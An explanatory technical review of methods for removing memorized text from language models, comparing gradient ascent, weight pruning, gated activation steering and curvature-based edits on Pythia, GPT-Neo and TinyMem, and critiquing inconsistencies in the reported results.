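Retraining Pythia without a sensitive text would remove the text's influence but cost as much as the original training. Researchers have therefore tried to remove memorized text from trained models by training them further, deleting weights or correcting their internal states while they generate text. These methods often stop a model from reproducing a text after the prompt used in the test. But the model can still reproduce it when given a different prompt, and it usually gets worse at predicting other text.

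### Three meanings of removal

Studies of unlearning can have three goals. The easiest is to stop the model from continuing a given prompt with the original text word for word. A harder goal is to remove the information, so that nobody can recover the text with other prompts, repeated sampling or further training. The hardest is to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the text.

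A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. If it writes a phone number with one wrong digit, it no longer reproduces the exact text but still leaks most of the number. A model may also reproduce a text it never trained on, as Bordt and Pawelczyk found when they retrained OLMo-2-1B without exact copies of text it had memorized.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exact unlearning methods, which guarantee that a piece of data plays no part in a model's training objective, from approximate methods, which offer only experimental evidence. All the methods below are approximate, and most of the evidence for them comes from testing whether the model still reproduces a sequence exactly.

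### Gradient ascent

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so the most direct way to undo that training is to raise the loss again. Gradient ascent does this in four steps.

1. Run the model on the target text and calculate the loss on the memorized continuation.
2. Calculate the gradient $g$ of this loss for every weight.
3. Move the weights in the direction that raises the loss, which reverses the sign in the usual training rule:

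$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta \, g$$

4. Repeat until the model no longer recites the text.

The method is hard to control because its steps tend to grow as it succeeds. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has the size

$$\left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \right| = 1 - p$$

This gradient shrinks during ordinary training because $p$ rises. Gradient ascent lowers $p$, so the gradient grows from 0.05 at $p = 0.95$ to 0.95 at $p = 0.05$. The loss also has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

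Taking gradient ascent too far defeats the goal of removing all influence of a text. A model that never trained on the text would still assign fairly high probability to many of its tokens. If gradient ascent pushes those probabilities far below that level, the unusually high loss is a sign that the text was in the training data.

Researchers therefore often add a penalty for changes to the model's predictions on other text, as Stoehr and colleagues did with GPT-Neo. How much memorization gradient ascent can remove without serious damage varies widely. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) studied two small models fine-tuned on dialogues or mathematics problems. It reports the largest reduction in recitation that each method achieved while the model kept at least 90 percent of its usefulness on other inputs. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.2-1B, this was 95.5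 percent for the dialogues and 4.5 percent for the mathematics problems. On Qwen3-0.6B, it was 3.3 percent for the dialogues and zero for the mathematics problems.

### Stress tests with altered prompts

A method that raises the loss on a text after one prompt may have little effect after other prompts. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M, using memorized paragraphs with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. They removed the continuations using three methods: gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning (which changes only a small share of the weights) and switching off neurons.

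They then prompted each edited model with about 1,000 altered versions of the original prompt. Some versions kept only the end of the prompt, as few as its last 20 tokens, or included up to 20 tokens of the continuation. In others, they replaced one word with a similar word suggested by ChatGPT. For each sequence, they recorded the longest match with the memorized text that any altered prompt produced. The table shows the average length of these matches in tokens.

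| Method | Original prompt | Prompt shortened or extended | One word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of sequences that the researchers could recover in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. The altered prompts include the original one, so the rise consists entirely of sequences that had seemed to be gone. The share of those that came back was

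$$\frac{56 - 22}{100 - 22} \approx 44\%$$

Neuron pruning did better, but the pruned model often responded to the altered prompts with repetitive nonsense. Its low memorization scores may therefore be partly due to general damage to the model rather than forgetting.

The test is demanding because the extended prompts give the model some of the text it was supposed to forget, and the longest of 1,000 matches will include some tokens matched by chance. A model that never trained on a passage would probably match a few tokens too, which could explain part of the rise from 4 to 14 for neuron pruning, but not matches of 35 tokens. Researchers could measure this with the Pythia models from Huang and colleagues' insertion experiments, which included a control model that never trained on the inserted passages. They could unlearn an inserted passage in the treatment model, then give both models the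 same altered prompts. If the edited model matched the control on these prompts, on repeated sampling and on loss, that would be good evidence that the passage's influence was gone.

### TinyMem and a comparison of 17 methods

Testing many methods on models with billions of parameters is slow, and researchers rarely have a reliable list of what such a model has memorized. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore built TinyMem, a suite of models with between 418,000 and 9.6 million parameters. Some learn number sequences in which each term is the previous term plus a constant or multiplied by a constant. Others learn text from Wikipedia.

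The researchers planted two kinds of unwanted sequence in the training data. In a "noise" sequence, some tokens are off by one, so 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 11. In a "backdoor" sequence, every token after a certain trigger is the same. A model has memorized a noise sequence if it reproduces the errors when prompted with the correct first half. A model that relied on the general pattern would give the correct continuation instead, so memorization is easy to distinguish from general ability.

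Three of the 17 methods change the original training to discourage memorization. For instance, spectral norm regularization penalizes weights that make the model very sensitive to small changes in its input, and loss truncation skips the examples with the highest loss. Another three methods fine-tune the finished model on clean data. The remaining 11, including the five localization methods that Chang and colleagues tested on Pythia, look for neurons or weights that the memorized text depends on and switch them off.

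The table shows a selection of results for the four-layer models. "Maths" refers to the multiplication sequences.

| Method | Maths, noise: memorized | Maths, noise: accuracy | Text, noise: memorized | Text, noise: perplexity | Text, backdoor: memorized | Text, backdoor: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 97.0% | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Spectral norm | 0.1% | 96.8% | 16.5% | 57.6 | 16.5% | 57.6 |
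| Fine-tuning on all clean data | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 51.8 | 0% | 57.9 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1% | 94.7% | 0% | 69.9 | 100% | 63.0 |
| Activations | 0% | 87.4% | 0% | 58.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Subnet | 0.8% | 92.8% | 0% | 60.4 | 96.8% | 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1% | 96.1% | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 |

The spectral norm results for text are almost identical for noise and backdoors, which may be a copying error. Zhang and colleagues repeated the backdoor test and found that a model trained with this method still reproduced 100 percent of the backdoor sequences.

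Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that their own method, BalancedSubnet, is the best of the 17 methods. It was the only one of the 11 pruning methods to remove the backdoor from the text model. But fine-tuning on clean data removed all the memorized sequences in every setting without lowering accuracy, and it improved the perplexity of the text models. The researchers reject fine-tuning because it is slow. It took about an hour on the text models, while BalancedSubnet took 93 seconds for noise and 15 minutes for the backdoor. A developer who had to remove a text only once might well prefer fine-tuning despite the hour's wait. Fine-tuning could take much longer on a model the size of Pythia, but the researchers didn't try it there.

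The planted errors also make removal look easier than it would be for real text. A TinyMem model that forgets a noise sequence can produce the correct pattern instead. Most of what Pythia memorized is ordinary text such as licences and Bible verses, and the weights that store it may also help the model write similar text.

### How BalancedSubnet chooses weights

BalancedSubnet searches for a set of weights that the model needs for the memorized text but not for other text. It learns which weights to switch off, without changing the values of the others.

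1. Give every weight a random score.
2. Take a batch that mixes memorized sequences with random ordinary text.
3. Switch off a fixed share of the weights in each layer, choosing those with the highest scores.
4. Run the model on the batch and combine the losses on the two kinds of text.
5. Adjust the scores to reduce the combined loss, then return to step 2.
6. After up to 20 passes through the text, switch off the highest-scoring weights permanently.

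The combined loss is

$$J = \lambda \, L_{\text{ordinary}} - (1 - \lambda) \, L_{\text{memorized}}$$

Because of the minus sign, a higher loss on the memorized text lowers the objective, and $\lambda$ sets how much preserving ordinary text matters. With $\lambda = 0.9$, raising the loss on memorized text by 1 improves the objective only if the loss on ordinary text rises by less than $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11. The simpler method, Subnet, uses only the memorized text.

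Each weight is either on or off, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to the scores. Step 5 therefore uses a straight-through estimator, a standard method that calculates gradients as if each switch varied continuously.

### BalancedSubnet on Pythia

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested eight of the pruning methods on Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B. For each model, they used the 505 sequences that Chang and colleagues had selected because the model could almost reproduce them. They applied a stricter test, which required the model to reproduce the next 40 tokens exactly after a 32-token prompt. The 2.8B model passed on 53.47 percent of its sequences and the 6.9B model on 89.31 percent. Across the Pile as a whole, rather than these selected sequences, both models memorized only about 1 percent of sequences.

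| Method | 2.8B: memorized | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: memorized | 6.9B: perplexity | 6.9B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 | 58 seconds |
| Activations | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 | 21 seconds |
| Greedy | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Durable | 6.9% | 35.5 | 6.1% | 33.1 | 10 seconds |
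| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 | 4 minutes |

(Durable switches off the weights with the largest gradients on the memorized text. Greedy removes weights one at a time and also takes ordinary text into account.)

BalancedSubnet offers the best compromise in the table. After pruning, the 6.9B model could reproduce 33 of the 505 sequences, down from 451, but its perplexity rose by 17 percent. In the 2.8B model, perplexity rose by only 5 percent. The researchers also edited three earlier checkpoints of each model and got similar results.

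The comparison favours BalancedSubnet because the researchers tried more settings for it than for the other methods. They tried 72 combinations for BalancedSubnet, 18 for Hard Concrete and only one for Greedy, which was too slow to repeat. For each method, they reported the result with the lowest sum of the percentage changes in memorization and perplexity, so a method with more attempts was more likely to get a good result by luck. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since BalancedSubnet also did well on most of the TinyMem models.

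The perplexities are also hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.24 for the same unedited 6.9B model on random Pile text, about a quarter of the 19.46 that Sakarvadia and colleagues report. Sakarvadia and colleagues may have used shorter passages, or averaged the perplexities of individual passages, which lets a few very difficult ones raise the average sharply. Either way, increases in perplexity aren't comparable between the two studies.

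The paper doesn't describe any test on memorized sequences that the researchers left out of the pruning, so it's unclear whether BalancedSubnet disrupts recitation in general or only recitation of the sequences used in the pruning. A developer would need to know which, because an edit that works only on known sequences wouldn't prevent leaks that nobody has discovered yet.

### Correcting activations during generation

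Gated Subspace Steering, a method by Zhang and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged. As the model generates text, the method checks its internal state at each token and corrects that state only if it resembles one that occurs when the model recites memorized text.

To find such states, they compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text, such as a much earlier checkpoint. For each token $x_t$, they calculate

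$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the preceding tokens. Suppose that the training data contain a sentence giving someone's phone number. Both models expect the word "is" after "phone number", so $\omega_t$ is close to zero there. Only the model that has memorized the number expects its digits, so $\omega_t$ is large for those.

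The rest of the calibration turns this comparison into something that works without the reference model.

1. Run both models on sample text and divide the tokens into those with $\omega_t$ above zero and the rest.
2. At one layer, record the model's internal state $h_t$ at each token, and the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to that state.
3. For each group of tokens, add up the products $h_t g_t^\top$ into a matrix, and subtract the second matrix from the first.
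4. Find the pair of directions that contributes most to this difference. One becomes the probe $u$, which detects the states to correct, and the other becomes the steer $v$, which sets the direction of the correction.
5. Choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ that the probe's response, $u \cdot h_t$, exceeds for a small share of tokens in sample text, usually 10 percent.

During generation, the correction at the chosen layer is

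$$h_t' = h_t - \beta \, \frac{\max(0, \; u \cdot h_t - \varepsilon)}{\max(u \cdot v, \; 0.001)} \, v$$

The first maximum is the gate, which equals zero when the response is below the threshold and so leaves the state unchanged. The strength $\beta$ sets the fraction of the excess to remove. With a threshold of 5, a response of 8 and $\beta = 0.2$, the correction removes a fifth of the excess of 3, lowering the response to 7.4, as long as $u \cdot v$ is at least 0.001.

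Zhang and colleagues used this version for their Pythia experiments. They used a related version on TinyMem, and they prove that the related version finds the best possible directions for a simplified form of the problem.

The comparison with a reference model detects training exposure. In an experiment with artificial sequences that only some models had trained on, $\omega_t$ identified the tokens that benefited most from training almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.99). In Pile text, tokens with a positive $\omega_t$ were 7.7 times as likely as others to begin a 20-token verbatim passage. But an early checkpoint is also worse at predicting text in general. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, between 47 and 94 percent of all tokens had a positive $\omega_t$, so the group meant to represent memorization contains many ordinary tokens.

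### Results of the correction

On Pythia 6.9B, the correction lowered the share of test sequences that the model could recite from 89.31 to 6.96 percent, but perplexity rose by 50 percent, from 19.46 to 29.15. On the 2.8B model, the share fell from 52.87 to 6.93 percent, and perplexity rose by 30 percent, from 21.75 to 28.26.

Zhang and colleagues write that these tests used 1,632 sequences from the Pile, which is almost certainly a mistake. The 6.9B model would have memorized about 19 sequences in a random sample of that size, but they report that it had memorized 89.31 percent at the start. That figure is identical to the one in Sakarvadia and colleagues' study and corresponds to 451 of the 505 selected sequences. That study measured perplexity on a sample of 1,632 sequences.

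The paper also reports results for the pruning methods that conflict sharply with the earlier ones. The table compares the two sets for the 6.9B model.

| Method | 2024 study: memorized | 2024 study: perplexity | 2026 study: memorized | 2026 study: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 19.5 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 13.7% | 27.0 | 87.6% | 17.6 |
| Activations | 7.1% | 25.5 | 30.3% | 18.3 |
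| Subnet | 3.2% | 29.4 | 85.0% | 17.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.5% | 22.7 | 86.7% | 17.2 |
| Gated correction | – | – | 7.0% | 29.2 |

In the 2026 results, four methods of deleting parts of the model all appear to improve its text prediction, which is implausible, especially for Subnet, which isn't designed to preserve performance on ordinary text. More likely, the perplexities of the pruned models were measured on different text from the starting value of 19.46. Some other entries, such as the running time of BalancedSubnet, are identical to those in the earlier study, so the table seems to mix copied and new results.

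If the 2024 figures are right, BalancedSubnet removes as much memorization from the 6.9B model as the gated correction does, with about a third of the increase in perplexity. That would weaken the claim that the correction compares well with other methods. The correction's large speed advantage is also partly due to the researchers leaving calibration out of the 0.21 seconds they report for the 6.9B model.

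A later experiment on the 2.8B model gave more favourable results. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the correction on 70 percent of the 505 sequences and tested it on the other 30 percent. With a stronger correction at a different layer, the model recited 9.7 percent of the held-out sequences, compared with about 53 percent of the full set without correction. Perplexity rose about 12 percent, from 22.35 to 25.04.

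The held-out test is more informative than the main one because it shows that the correction interferes with something the model uses to recite many different texts. This is useful to a developer who doesn't know what a model has memorized, but it also means that the method, in this form, can't remove one person's details while leaving the model able to quote the Bible.

The gate is less selective than its name suggests. Even if it opened for only 10 percent of tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it would open at least once in 40 tokens would be

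$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 98.5\%$$

In practice, the gate opened at least once in 97 percent of memorized continuations and 78 percent of ordinary ones. On ordinary text, the correction made the model wrong about 5.8 percent of the tokens tested. Requiring two tokens in a row above the threshold reduced the share of ordinary continuations in which the gate opened to 50 percent, and the share of tokens with these errors to 3.3 percent. Exact reproduction of the first 20 tokens rose only from 14.2 to 17.5 percent, compared with 66.5 percent without the correction.

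### What remains after the correction

The correction does not remove anything from the weights, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This limits the method to models that people use through a service run by the developer, because anyone who downloads a Pythia model can run it without the correction.

Even with the correction on, the model still reproduces much of the text in slightly different words. In one test on the 2.8B model, the share of sequences reproduced exactly fell from 46.1 to 8.9 percent, but the share reproduced only approximately fell just from 42.2 to 34.1 percent, leaving 43 percent with an exact or approximate copy. In another test, a weak correction increased the share of outputs that had a similar meaning to the original without matching it exactly, from 30.7 to 35.6 percent.

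In one example of such a near-copy from the paper, the model completes a notice about a forum that has moved. With the correction, it leaves out the bracketed words "if necessary" but otherwise gives the same opening instructions before switching to a different standard notice. This would count as a successful removal under the 40-token test.

The results for personal information depend heavily on repetition. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100 invented customer records, each with an email address, a phone number and an account number. When each record appeared three times in the training data, the uncorrected model reproduced 77 of the 100 in full. A strong correction reduced this to one, but the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 61 to 22 percent. When each record appeared eight times, the model still reproduced 84 complete records and all 100 email addresses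 after the same correction.

### Editing weights by curvature

A general edit to the weights would avoid two of these limitations, since it needs no list of texts and nobody can switch it off. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) tests an edit that uses the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss starts to rise as the weights move in a given direction, to choose what to prune. Averaged over a lot of text, curvature should be high in directions that most text depends on and low in directions that serve only a few memorized sequences. Pruning the low-curvature directions should therefore harm memorization more than general ability.

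The method estimates curvature with K-FAC, a standard approximation. In language models of two sizes, it suppressed a wider range of memorized text than a baseline called BSN, which appears to be BalancedSubnet. The difference was greatest for memorized text that neither method had used. Models edited with BSN often produced nonsense when given memorized text, and sometimes when given ordinary text. This suggests that BalancedSubnet's low memorization scores on Pythia may partly reflect broken output, as with neuron pruning in GPT-Neo.

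The curvature method still needs some examples of memorized text, because the researchers used them to test edits to different layers and pick the best ones. They also tested the method on ViT-Base, an image classifier trained with 10 percent of its labels wrong. Editing the MLPs in layers 0 and 11 reduced the share of memorized wrong labels from over 80 percent to 3.5 percent, and the classifier then gave most of those images their true label. Its accuracy on new images also improved. But images with wrong labels are an easy case because the classifier, much like the TinyMem models, has a correct answer to return to.

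### Training a model for later removal

Developers could try to keep memorized text in a separate part of the model from the start of training, instead of searching for it in a finished model. Example-tied dropout, a method from Maini and colleagues' work on image classifiers, reserves most of the network for general learning and updates that part at every step. It also assigns each training example a small random set of extra units, which are active only when that example is in the batch. After training, the developer deletes the extra units and whatever the model stored in them.

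The method removed memorization from image classifiers, but it failed when Sakarvadia and colleagues tested it on four-layer TinyMem models. Memorization fell to almost zero, but the models also lost much of their ability. On the number sequences with planted noise, accuracy fell from 97.0 to 41.6 percent. The text models' perplexity stayed above 500 throughout training, compared with about 57 for a normal model. The extra units may have absorbed general knowledge along with the memorized details, leaving too little in the rest of the model.

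Duplicates would also be a problem in a dataset like the Pile. A licence notice that appears in thousands of files would train a different set of extra units for each file, but it would train the shared part every time, so the shared part could memorize it. To prevent this, developers would have to assign the same units to every copy of a passage, including copies with small differences.

### Localization and removal

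The Pythia results suggest that finding the right parts of a model is not the main obstacle to removing memorized sequences, because better localization did not always lead to better removal. Hard Concrete beat Activations in both of Chang and colleagues' benchmarks, which dealt with one text at a time. But in the tests on all 505 sequences together, the 6.9B model recited less after pruning with Activations than with Hard Concrete, in both the 2024 and the 2026 results.

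Removing a small set of weights can also stop recitation even when the model uses those weights for other things. Greedy switched off 0.001 percent of the 6.9B model's weights, or about 69,000, and the model could then recite 1.4 percent of the test sequences. But its perplexity rose by 78 percent, because it needed those weights for ordinary text too.

BalancedSubnet did much less damage, although it switched off far more weights. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that it pruned roughly 2 to 10 percent of the weights in the Pythia models. In the 6.9B model, that is at least 138 million weights, or about 330,000 for each of the 418 sequences the model stopped reciting. This looks more like a search for a large set of weights that the model doesn't need for ordinary text than the precise localization the researchers describe. BalancedSubnet seems to have done less damage because it penalizes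 harm to performance on ordinary text. Subnet, which lacks that penalty, raised the 6.9B model's perplexity by 10 points, compared with 3.3 for BalancedSubnet.

So far, better localization has not led to better removal. The most successful methods measure the harm to other text directly, and some don't try to find where a particular text is stored. Huang and colleagues argue that memorized text is so closely tied to general language ability that removing it will always be very difficult without making the model worse. The 2024 Pythia results are compatible with this, since every method that removed most of the memorization also raised perplexity. But the smallest increase was only 5 percent, so better methods may be possible.

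None of these results show that anyone can remove a single memorized text from Pythia and leave its other memorized texts intact. The pruning studies removed hundreds of sequences at once and measured the damage on random text, most of which the model had never memorized. An edit that stopped the model from reciting any memorized text would score just as well on those tests as one that removed only the chosen sequences.
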